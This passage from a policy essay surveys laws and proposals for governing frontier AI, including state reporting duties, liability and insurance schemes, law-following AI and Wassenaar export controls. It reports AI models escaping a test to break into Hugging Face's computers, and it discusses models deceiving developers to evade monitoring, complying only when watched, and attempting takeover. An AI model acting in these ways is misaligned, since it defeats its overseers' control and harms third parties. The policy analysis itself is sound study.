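Under that last commitment, which looks like a development limit, the company decides for itself which risks are acceptable. A duty that applies during development also seems to conflict with an article that excludes development. Pistillo avoids this conflict by treating the early duties as attached to models that the act covers anyway. So a company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to consider the risks while training it, but one that never sells or uses the model there can ignore the act, however dangerous the model is.

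Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request corrective measures. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are serious powers over a company with European customers, but they are less useful against a model that is dangerous inside the company, because the developer still has the weights after a recall.

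### California's duties start with training

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). DeepSeek-R1 would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 25. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

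A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the review before the company releases a model "or use[s] it extensively internally". It must address risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

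The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Employees responsible for safety may report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. These rules can apply before a model has any customers, but the law's public report on each model is due only when the company releases it.

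So the claim that law acts only at deployment is wrong about California. But much of what the state requires is information about rules that the company wrote for itself. The law sets no maximum risk, requires no permission to train and gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a project. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law classifies as large.

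A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If it has promised to stop training when a model shows a certain ability, the attorney general can sue it for continuing. But the developer decides whether to make such a promise, and it may change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois add registration and audits

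The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges a limit of this approach: "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act mostly requires developers to disclose what care they take. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that amendments had brought it closer to California's law and given it the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

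The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so it too can apply before release. A company must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and both states allow only 24 hours if somebody faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to a new state office, DIGIT. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance requires these summaries every quarter, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

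New York will also have some ability to check companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. Large developers must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027. The state may take action against those that don't, although a spokesperson declined to explain how.

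Illinois has the provision that most resembles a licence to develop AI. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but the company does not have to show that the model is safe. The penalty for not complying is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model.

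The audits may matter more. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as going a significant step beyond California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and its payment may not depend on the result. It must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

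An auditor could discover, for example, that a company broke its framework by assessing a model only after staff had used it for months, and officials would not have to rely on the company's own account to find this out. The audit tests compliance with the framework and mostly does not cover whether the framework was strict enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms have both AI safety expertise and formal auditing experience. The first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

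### The federal government asks for early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Standard reported that it ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also mentions the development of models, but it provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. It does not forbid licensing under some other power, and it could not stop Congress from requiring licences by law.

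The order sets up a voluntary process, not a licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government to examine a model that is still under development. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

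A company that takes part may learn something useful, because an intelligence agency can test for weaknesses the company does not know about. But a company can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap, along with narrow criteria for covered models and a review period that may be too short. Earlier agreements gave a federal standards agency access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but did not include every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

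The 30 days also come before a model goes to outside partners, but the developer's staff may already have been using it for some time. Because the tests concern hacking, a model that was good at deceiving its developers but poor at hacking might never qualify as covered. The government can act more forcefully. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration used export rules to require Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber abilities.

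### The break-ins of 2026

The harm in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came from OpenAI's test and did not depend on any customer using the models. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July, and another incident arose in an OpenAI training run on 20 September. The Hugging Face case was a computer intrusion, though, which is far less serious than the permanent harm that most worries advocates of a ban.

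Few of the rules described above were ready for it. Of the three state laws only California's was in force in July, and the Commission's enforcement powers began the following month. California's definition of a reportable incident also turns out to be narrow. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
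- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would not meet the first three conditions. Under the fourth, lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI or simply found a way out, and about what the test was designed to elicit. So a company whose models broke into another company's computers might not have to report the incident to California.

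The first condition is stranger still, since it counts the theft of weights that METR worries about only once the theft has led to injury or death. California's legislators did think of a broader version, because the same act's whistleblower protections also cover property damage from stolen weights. Illinois copied the narrower definition for its own reports, so its 72-hour deadline will bring faster reports of the same limited set of events.

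Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main computer-crime statute, which the order names, generally applies to people who meant to gain access without permission. If a model leaves a test without its engineers' knowledge, there may be no one to prosecute under that statute. A company that suffers a break-in can still sue the developer for negligence, since the new state laws leave other legal duties in place, and a court could order compensation for ordinary damage of this size.

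The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into AI companies without needing a special AI law. An inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, and any penalty would come long after the conduct it punished.

None of the state laws would have let an official halt the tests or the training. The companies that paused training in 2026 did so voluntarily. Their pauses show that a developer can stop when it wants to, but it can also choose to resume. SB 53 would hold a company to a pause only if the company had promised one in its published framework.

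The record therefore supports the complaint that existing rules come too late, but not for the reason the argument gives. Lawmakers in three states were able to write duties that begin with training, but they chose to ask for information instead of giving anyone the power to refuse. They could still change that. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency switches that could isolate or shut down a model acting out of control. The Sanders–Casar bill, which is still in committee, would pause training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

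## Could better law manage the risk without limiting development?

Legislators could strengthen the present laws without banning the development of superhuman AI. So far, they have mostly asked developers for information. They could also charge developers for the risks they take, require AI systems themselves to obey the law, prepare society to withstand attacks, or supervise the companies closely. Any of these measures would have to work even if nobody can predict what a superhuman system will do and some of the harm it could cause is permanent.

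### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay in advance for the risk of catastrophes that no court could make them pay for afterwards. He explains his proposal in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and summarises it in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and an unusual use of punitive damages. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would award them when an AI system causes a survivable accident that could have gone much worse. His example is a system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some, who fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky to discover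 that the system would do this in a drug trial, rather than in a setting where it could have done far more harm.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the award to a particular plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this figure over all compensable harms.

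The hypothetical project described earlier would gain its developer $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, so the developer expects to pay nothing for it. *N* is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of a smaller accident first, with $1 billion in injuries, and no other accidents are possible. *C*ₜ is then $0.5 billion. If the accident happens, the victims' loss is twice *C*ₜ, so the court awards them twice *N*, or $200 billion. A 50% chance of paying $200 billion is an expected cost of $100 billion, which equals the expected harm of the catastrophe. This is more than the $50 billion gain, so the developer abandons the project.

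The award has to be twice *N* because the developer has an even chance of escaping it. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but later suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. A court that followed that suggestion would award only $100 billion, and the project would roughly break even.

The incentive disappears if warning accidents are unlikely. With a 10% chance of one, the award would have to be $1 trillion to keep the expected cost at $100 billion. But the developer has only $500 billion, so it expects to lose at most $50 billion, which is what the project would earn. With a 1% chance, it expects to lose $5 billion, so it builds. Developers could even cause this deliberately by training away the small, embarrassing failures while leaving the underlying dangerous tendency. Weil acknowledges this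 danger and includes the last fraction in the formula partly to counter it, but a larger award does not add any deterrent for a company that already could not pay the smaller one.

Weil also concedes that his scheme would work badly where decision-makers expect few near misses. Supporters of a ban most fear a system clever enough to hide its aims until it could achieve them, and such a system would produce few near misses. Weil replies that some systems would attempt a takeover and fail, and that others would have narrow or short-term goals and not mind being caught. The incidents of 2026 support his reply for current models. Hugging Face survived its break-in and could sue, and a court applying Weil's formula could have added damages for the greater harm that models able to escape a test might have caused.

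Somebody would still have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a system could follow each of several paths to catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so, to give the jury a minimum figure. Such tests are only as reliable as the model's behaviour under testing. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk's size. This is fair, and officials applying liability need not know how to make a system safe, as they would to write detailed safety rules. But a tenfold error in *N* causes a tenfold error in the award, whereas a legislature that bans a category of system only has to decide that the risk is too high.

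### Problems that a larger award would not solve

Existing American law would not permit the $200 billion award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts do not base them on injuries that never happened. A statute could change both rules, but the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be valid, and the ratio here is 200 to 1. Strict liability is an easier reform. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose it on frontier developers, allow class actions, and void contracts that shift the cost to others. The political record is less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with an earlier California bill that did focus on liability and that the governor vetoed.

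Strict liability may not be necessary either. Weil argues that negligence depends only on whether a developer took reasonable precautions, so a developer would not be liable for deciding to build a system that no known precaution would make safe. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disagrees. A drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages. If he is right, unpredictability makes the developer's legal position worse, and ordinary law already has a rule against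 releasing systems that nobody can make safe.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that lawsuits cannot govern the most advanced AI, partly because they discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that tests for a risk creates documents that plaintiffs can use to show that it knew about the risk. The same problem is common with toxic chemicals, but it is more serious with AI because governments depend on AI companies for most of what they know about the risks. Lawsuits can also encourage a company to gamble. If the $500 billion developer has caused an accident and expects a judgment of $600 billion, it will go bankrupt unless it makes a great deal of money quickly. A further accident would cost it nothing, so racing to build a more powerful system may be its most profitable choice.

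He suggests extra damages for companies that failed to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. These measures would help, since directors would be risking their own money, but he doubts they would fully offset the bad incentives. Liability also does little to encourage safety research because, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, such research is a public good, and the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit.

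### Insurers as gatekeepers

Compulsory insurance would address a different problem, that some developers sincerely believe the risk is tiny. Under Weil's proposal, companies would need more cover as their systems' dangerous abilities increased. The amount required before training would depend on the abilities they expected, and the amount required before deployment would depend on the abilities testers had measured. A developer who thought the risk was tiny would have to persuade an insurer, who would pay for the system's failures but earn nothing from its success.

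Weil puts the largest existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. The $200 billion award is 20 times larger. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a way to raise the limit by making rival companies jointly pay for damage that one of them cannot cover, with riskier companies paying more. This would also give rivals a reason to watch each other. But five companies worth $500 billion each could together pay only $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the loss in the example, and they would pay nothing if there were no courts left to enforce the requirement.

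Insurers have meanwhile been leaving the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It adds that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Those exclusions concern ordinary firms that use AI, but Weil accepts that under his rule a company unable to buy a policy could not train, so the rule would stop frontier training if insurers refused to cover that too. The most developed alternative to a development limit therefore contains one, which private insurers would administer instead of the government. Its strictness would depend on how much risk insurers were willing to take and could change with the market.

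### Systems that obey the law themselves

Damages influence a developer, who must then control the system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the system itself follow the law. Legislators would place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse an illegal order, as a good employee should. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that agents could have such duties without gaining the full rights of a legal person.

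Older versions of this idea required programmers to translate statutes into code, which works poorly for terms like "reasonable". Current models can read the statute itself, look up cases and reason about them with some reliability, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to consult lawyers on hard cases. The researchers worry most about governments using such agents. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, which makes tyranny harder, but a state staffed by obedient machines would lose that protection. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes that officials verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them government power.

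If the method worked, it would answer the argument from unpredictability well. The grandmaster's opponent can rely on him to keep his pieces on the board, and a system that reliably obeyed the law could likewise make surprising moves but would stay within known limits. The method would also act before any harm occurred, so it would work for permanent harm as well as for other kinds.

But the proposal assumes that developers can give a system a motive that lasts. *Law-Following AI* itself argues that agents will not follow the law by default. Developers would have to train them to follow it, and the same training methods have not stopped models from lying to users. A system that obeyed only while it was watched would pass the verification and remain dangerous. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe offered to recommend grants for this work provided that it did not distract researchers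 from "more important alignment issues". He seems not to have regarded the work then as a substitute for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The proposal makes part of that problem easier. Developers don't have to decide whose values a system should have, because legislatures have already settled many disputes, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate standard than a company's own choice. But developers would still have to motivate the system to follow the law. The law also has gaps, and a system motivated to obey its letter could do great damage legally if it read statutes better than any lawyer.

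Courts can use the idea without waiting for better training methods. Ramakrishnan suggests allowing a jury to infer that a developer was negligent when its model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into another company's computers. The victim would not need experts to explain what went wrong inside the model, and nobody would have to show what the model "intended". This reform would be useful for the incidents of 2026, but it still relies on holding the developer liable, so it has the same limits as other forms of developer liability.

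### Defences in society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumptions behind the case for a ban. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They consider "superintelligence" a confused idea because it blurs the difference between capability and power. They argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, and that people will have AI tools too. They would rather build resilience, making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands, because they believe it concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

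They list control methods that engineers use on other unreliable machinery. Operators can monitor a system, give it only the permissions its task requires ("least privilege"), and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. None of these methods depends on predicting the system's plans.

Computer security offers the best case for resilience. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing a model skilled at hacking may help defenders find and repair flaws more than it helps attackers exploit them, although he calls this an open question. He also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match his company's latest hacking abilities within 18 months. If Clark is right, restricting the first such model gives defenders at most 18 months, which helps mainly if they use the time to repair flaws.

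Capabilities rose quickly after the essay appeared. Ramakrishnan quotes Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, which reports that models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on a leading coding test in a single year. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announces that they have renamed their newsletter after the essay and are expanding it into a book for 2027. Their framework already explains higher scores, because it treats benchmarks as a measure of progress in methods. Useful products come later, and people take longer still to adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products".

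This explanation is plausible for the economy, where a hospital or a bank must reorganise its work before it benefits from a better model. It is compatible with almost any benchmark result, so rapid gains neither refute it nor give it much support. It fits internal deployment badly, because a developer can use its own model to write the next one without waiting for customers or for habits to change. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been through any process of adoption either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true.

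The Hugging Face case also shows that resilience lets defenders tolerate some failures, provided they can recover. Isolation, an ordinary engineering control, failed, but the harm was limited and the victim recovered. Defences against a permanent loss of human control would have to work every time, unless Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no system will get that much power.

### Rules for the company

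Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to large AI developers, whatever models they build or sell. A company is easier to identify than a dangerous model, and regulators can inspect its practices before anyone knows what its next system will do. They could examine how it trains and tests models, how it guards against dishonest employees, and how it uses unreleased models. The regime could range from disclosure requirements alone to supervision like that of nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its main task for now may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

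This method suits a technology that officials understand poorly, because regulators can follow the company's work as it develops instead of waiting for a product. Auditors and protected whistleblowers would tell the regulator what the company might prefer to leave out. But Ramakrishnan warns that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent testing organisations, that some probably still hold shares, and that the organisations depend on developers' goodwill for access. Compulsory access would remove that dependence. The method also has a gap if algorithms improve enough for a small firm to build a dangerous system, because a law for companies with $500 million in revenue will not apply to that firm.

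People also disagree about who should write the rules. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation with binding power over every frontier developer, subject to a government supervisor and appeal to the courts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the body that regulates American stockbrokers as an example of how an industry's own experts can keep rules up to date. However, those experts might also write lenient rules. ARI, an advocacy group, complained in 2026 that no existing law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate. It also said that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years.

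A rule requiring adequate safety would meet this complaint, but somebody would need authority to stop a company that could not satisfy it. Company-level regulation would then be a way of limiting development. Unlike a ban, it would leave open the possibility that some company will one day show that its work is safe.

### What would settle the dispute

In a 2026 exchange in the magazine *Persuasion*, Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty ban met the blunter objection that one cannot ban what does not exist. This is wrong as a claim about law, since the Outer Space Treaty forbade nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had put one there. The objection is stronger as a claim about drafting, because nobody can measure a system that has never been built, and the Soviet Union evaded even that treaty's simple wording. Supporters of a ban could propose prohibiting things that do exist, such as very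 large training runs, but they would then have to defend losing the harmless systems those runs would have produced.

Weil, who rejects a ban, describes the case that his own reforms cannot handle. A developer releases a system that seems safe given everything anyone could know, and it kills everybody. He says that only an outright ban could prevent this, and that preventing it is too much to ask of policy, partly because a ban would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. His opponents can accept his description and reply that this case is the one that matters.

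Reformers would have to show that such a case is very unlikely. Evidence that dangerous systems reliably fail in small ways first would suggest that damages and insurance could work. Evidence that models trained to follow the law still do so when they can detect that nobody is monitoring them would support the reformers more strongly. Another year of contained accidents would not be enough, because both sides expect such accidents from systems weaker than the ones in dispute. Supporters of a limit have to show that officials can identify the work to be stopped, that other countries would stop it too, and that the limit would prevent more harm than insurers and regulators could prevent by refusing coverage or approval.

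## How does the Wassenaar Arrangement work, and what has it achieved?

An international limit on building AI would need governments to agree on what to restrict and to enforce the same restriction at home. The participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement have done something similar since 1996 with their common lists of items that need an export licence. The arrangement has never limited what a country may build for itself, but its record is useful evidence of how well states with different interests can describe a technology, agree on the description and keep it up to date.

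### From a veto on sales to a shared list

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members, 17 by the end, never signed a treaty. They kept lists of nuclear, military and industrial items and made decisions unanimously, so any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

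European members resented the veto, complaining that the United States used it to delay their companies' deals while approving similar American ones. CoCom was also bad at stopping smuggling, since it had a staff of 14 in the 1980s and could not punish anyone. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with propeller-milling machines, which in the American view made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. The CIA estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology that reached the country.

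After the Cold War, CoCom's members concluded that its "East-West focus" was no longer a suitable basis for export controls, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*. They disbanded CoCom in March 1994. Two years later, 33 states, now including Russia, approved its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had negotiated it. India became the 42nd participant in December 2017.

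The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, whoever is buying them. Each state alone decides whether to allow an export, so a government can no longer veto another's sale. Participants still decide everything else by consensus, including what goes on the lists and who may join, so any one government can block an addition to the lists.

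### A laser's route through the system

Car makers cut and weld metal with powerful lasers that can also have military uses. Any participant may propose adding, changing or deleting a control-list entry for such a laser. Government specialists in an Experts Group then try to turn the military concern into quantities that a customs officer or an exporter can check. For one class of laser, these are its wavelength (975 to 1,150 nanometres), the spread of wavelengths in its beam, and its power. Participants are also supposed to consider whether other countries make the item, whether they can control its export in practice, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively.

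All 42 states must accept the result. They meet in Vienna every December, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they updated the laser entries in December 2025. Each state must write the changes into its own law before they bind exporters. The EU did this in a regulation that took effect on 20 November 2026, almost a year later. National Law Review (2026) reports that the general limit for single-mode lasers in this class rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. A German company selling a 1.5-kilowatt laser of this kind to a factory in Vietnam would have needed a licence on 19 November but not the next day, unless the beam's range of wavelengths was narrow enough to fall under a stricter limit.

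A 3-kilowatt laser still needs a licence, and German officials decide whether to grant it without consulting the other participants. If they refuse, Germany includes the refusal in totals that it sends to the others twice a year. If the laser were on the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that matter more to military programmes, Germany would report each refusal individually within 60 days and also send totals of the licences it had granted.

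A French company might now offer the same factory an essentially identical laser. France is free to approve the sale. If the item is on the Sensitive List and Germany refused it within the past three years, France must tell all the other participants within 60 days of the approval. Reporting the sale could be embarrassing, but it does not prevent it. The reports are confidential and cover only sales to countries outside the arrangement.

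The founding document provides for no inspections or penalties. Governments prosecute companies that break national export laws, but the arrangement cannot punish a government that grants licences too freely. France, Russia and Ukraine even recorded in a footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods.

China does not participate, and neither does Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The arrangement's most solid achievement may be that countries outside it can still copy its lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the arrangement's secretariat, calls the lists "a public good" and says the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A manufacturer that sells to several of these countries can classify its product once, in terms that all their customs offices understand. It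 is much harder to judge how far the lists have prevented dangerous build-ups of arms, because outsiders cannot see the licensing reports. Russia and Ukraine, both participants, have been at war since 2022.

### How the lists treat computers, software and knowledge

The lists have covered powerful computers from the start. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) includes digital computers with an "adjusted peak performance" (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops. The formula is

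APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

where *R* is the number of calculations that each processor can do per second, in trillions, and *W* is 0.9 for one type of processor (the vector processor) and 0.3 for the rest. Suppose an ordinary processor does 10,000 calculations per cycle and runs at 2 billion cycles per second. Its *R* is 20, so it adds 6 to the total. A machine with 11 of these processors scores 66 and escapes control, while one with 12 scores 72 and needs a licence.

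This measure fits scientific computing better than AI. It counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, so a processor that cannot handle such numbers is rated zero. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. The formula also adds processors together only if they share memory, not if they are merely connected by a network. In principle, a data centre full of chips built only for short numbers could train a very large model without containing any computer above the limit.

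The same category lists "neural computers", but the definition covers hardware that can itself change the connections between its components, so an ordinary processor running a neural network as software seems to fall outside it. The computer category has no entry for AI models.

The lists cover equipment, software and "technology", meaning know-how such as design data. Exporting know-how needs a licence if the know-how is required for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Development" includes everything before serial production, from design research to testing prototypes, but development itself does not need a licence.

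The participants have exempted much software and know-how from control. Software and technology are exempt if they are "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further distribution. Copyright alone does not cancel this exemption. Know-how is also exempt if it is the minimum that a patent application requires or basic scientific research, which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. Programs that ordinary buyers can purchase in shops and install themselves are mostly exempt too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) repeats these exemptions in EU law.

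If participants added AI models to the lists, the exemptions would leave large gaps. A paper that explains a better training method is in the public domain once it appears online. The same would presumably be true of model weights that anyone may download and pass on. A company could then need a licence to send its weights to a foreign bank, but the control would no longer apply once the company had published them without restrictions. National law would have to settle whether the first upload was itself an export. Weights released under terms that forbid passing them on would probably not qualify for the public-domain exemption.

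The research exemption would help AI companies less. A university study of why neural networks learn so well might qualify, but a company's work on its next model has an obvious practical aim. The exemption also appears only in the rules on technology, so it would not apply to model weights if officials classed them as software. These exemptions exist because officials cannot withdraw information that is already public, and few scientists would accept needing a licence for every conversation with a foreign colleague. Governments that controlled AI know-how would have to either accept the gaps these exemptions leave or restrict a good deal of ordinary science.

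### Encryption

Governments had already tried to control software that anyone could copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email strongly enough to defeat most eavesdroppers. US export rules then classed strong encryption as a weapon, but copies of PGP soon appeared abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years but never charged him. In 1995 he published the program's source code as a book, because export rules were looser for books than for disks, and foreigners could buy it and scan the code into a computer.

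In December 1998 the Wassenaar participants agreed to regulate encryption mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. They lifted controls on common kinds of encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits in mass-market products. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have 256 times as many to try at 64 bits as at 56. Keys of 56 bits were already too weak for serious use. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find one in under three days. In 2000 the participants dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

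The lists still cover encryption, in a separate chapter. The general exemption for retail software does not apply to it, but special notes exempt most consumer products. Encryption software in the public domain is also exempt, so the lists do not require a licence to share free encryption programs.

The controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products for some years, but they also left security weaknesses that were found much later. American rules had led companies to ship products with deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

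AI weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program, so the failure to contain encryption is strong evidence against licensing the export of weights that are already public. It is weaker evidence against restricting the hardware and training that produce them, because weights are much harder to create than an encryption program. One person could write PGP at home, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which officials have some chance of finding.

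### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the participants added entries on software for breaking into computers, to stop Western companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents. They defined "intrusion software" as a program that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data or makes the computer run instructions from outside. The controls apply to products used to create, deliver or command such programs, and to the know-how for developing the programs.

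When the US government published draft rules in 2015, security researchers were concerned that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Researchers often prove that a flaw exists by sending the company a working example of an attack, which could count as know-how for developing intrusion software. Google, Facebook and others objected that the rules would hamper testing and the reward schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws. They also doubted that the rules would do much about attackers in countries outside the arrangement.

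The participants revised the entries in 2017 so that people no longer need a licence to share know-how when reporting a vulnerability or responding to an attack. Officials may still check that this is an exporter's real purpose. The United States did not publish its own version of the rules until 2021, eight years after agreeing to the original entries.

Critics can fairly say that the experts wrote a control on an activity they did not understand well enough, and took four years to fix it. But the fix kept the controls on selling surveillance products. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether those controls have reduced such sales, because participants keep their licensing reports confidential.

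The intrusion entries would do little about AI systems that can hack. They cover software "specially designed or modified" to create or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model that is good at breaking into computers does not clearly meet this test, because its developer designed it for many other tasks. A version trained further for attacks might meet it. Even then, the developer would need a licence only to export it, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

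### The entries that Russia reportedly blocked

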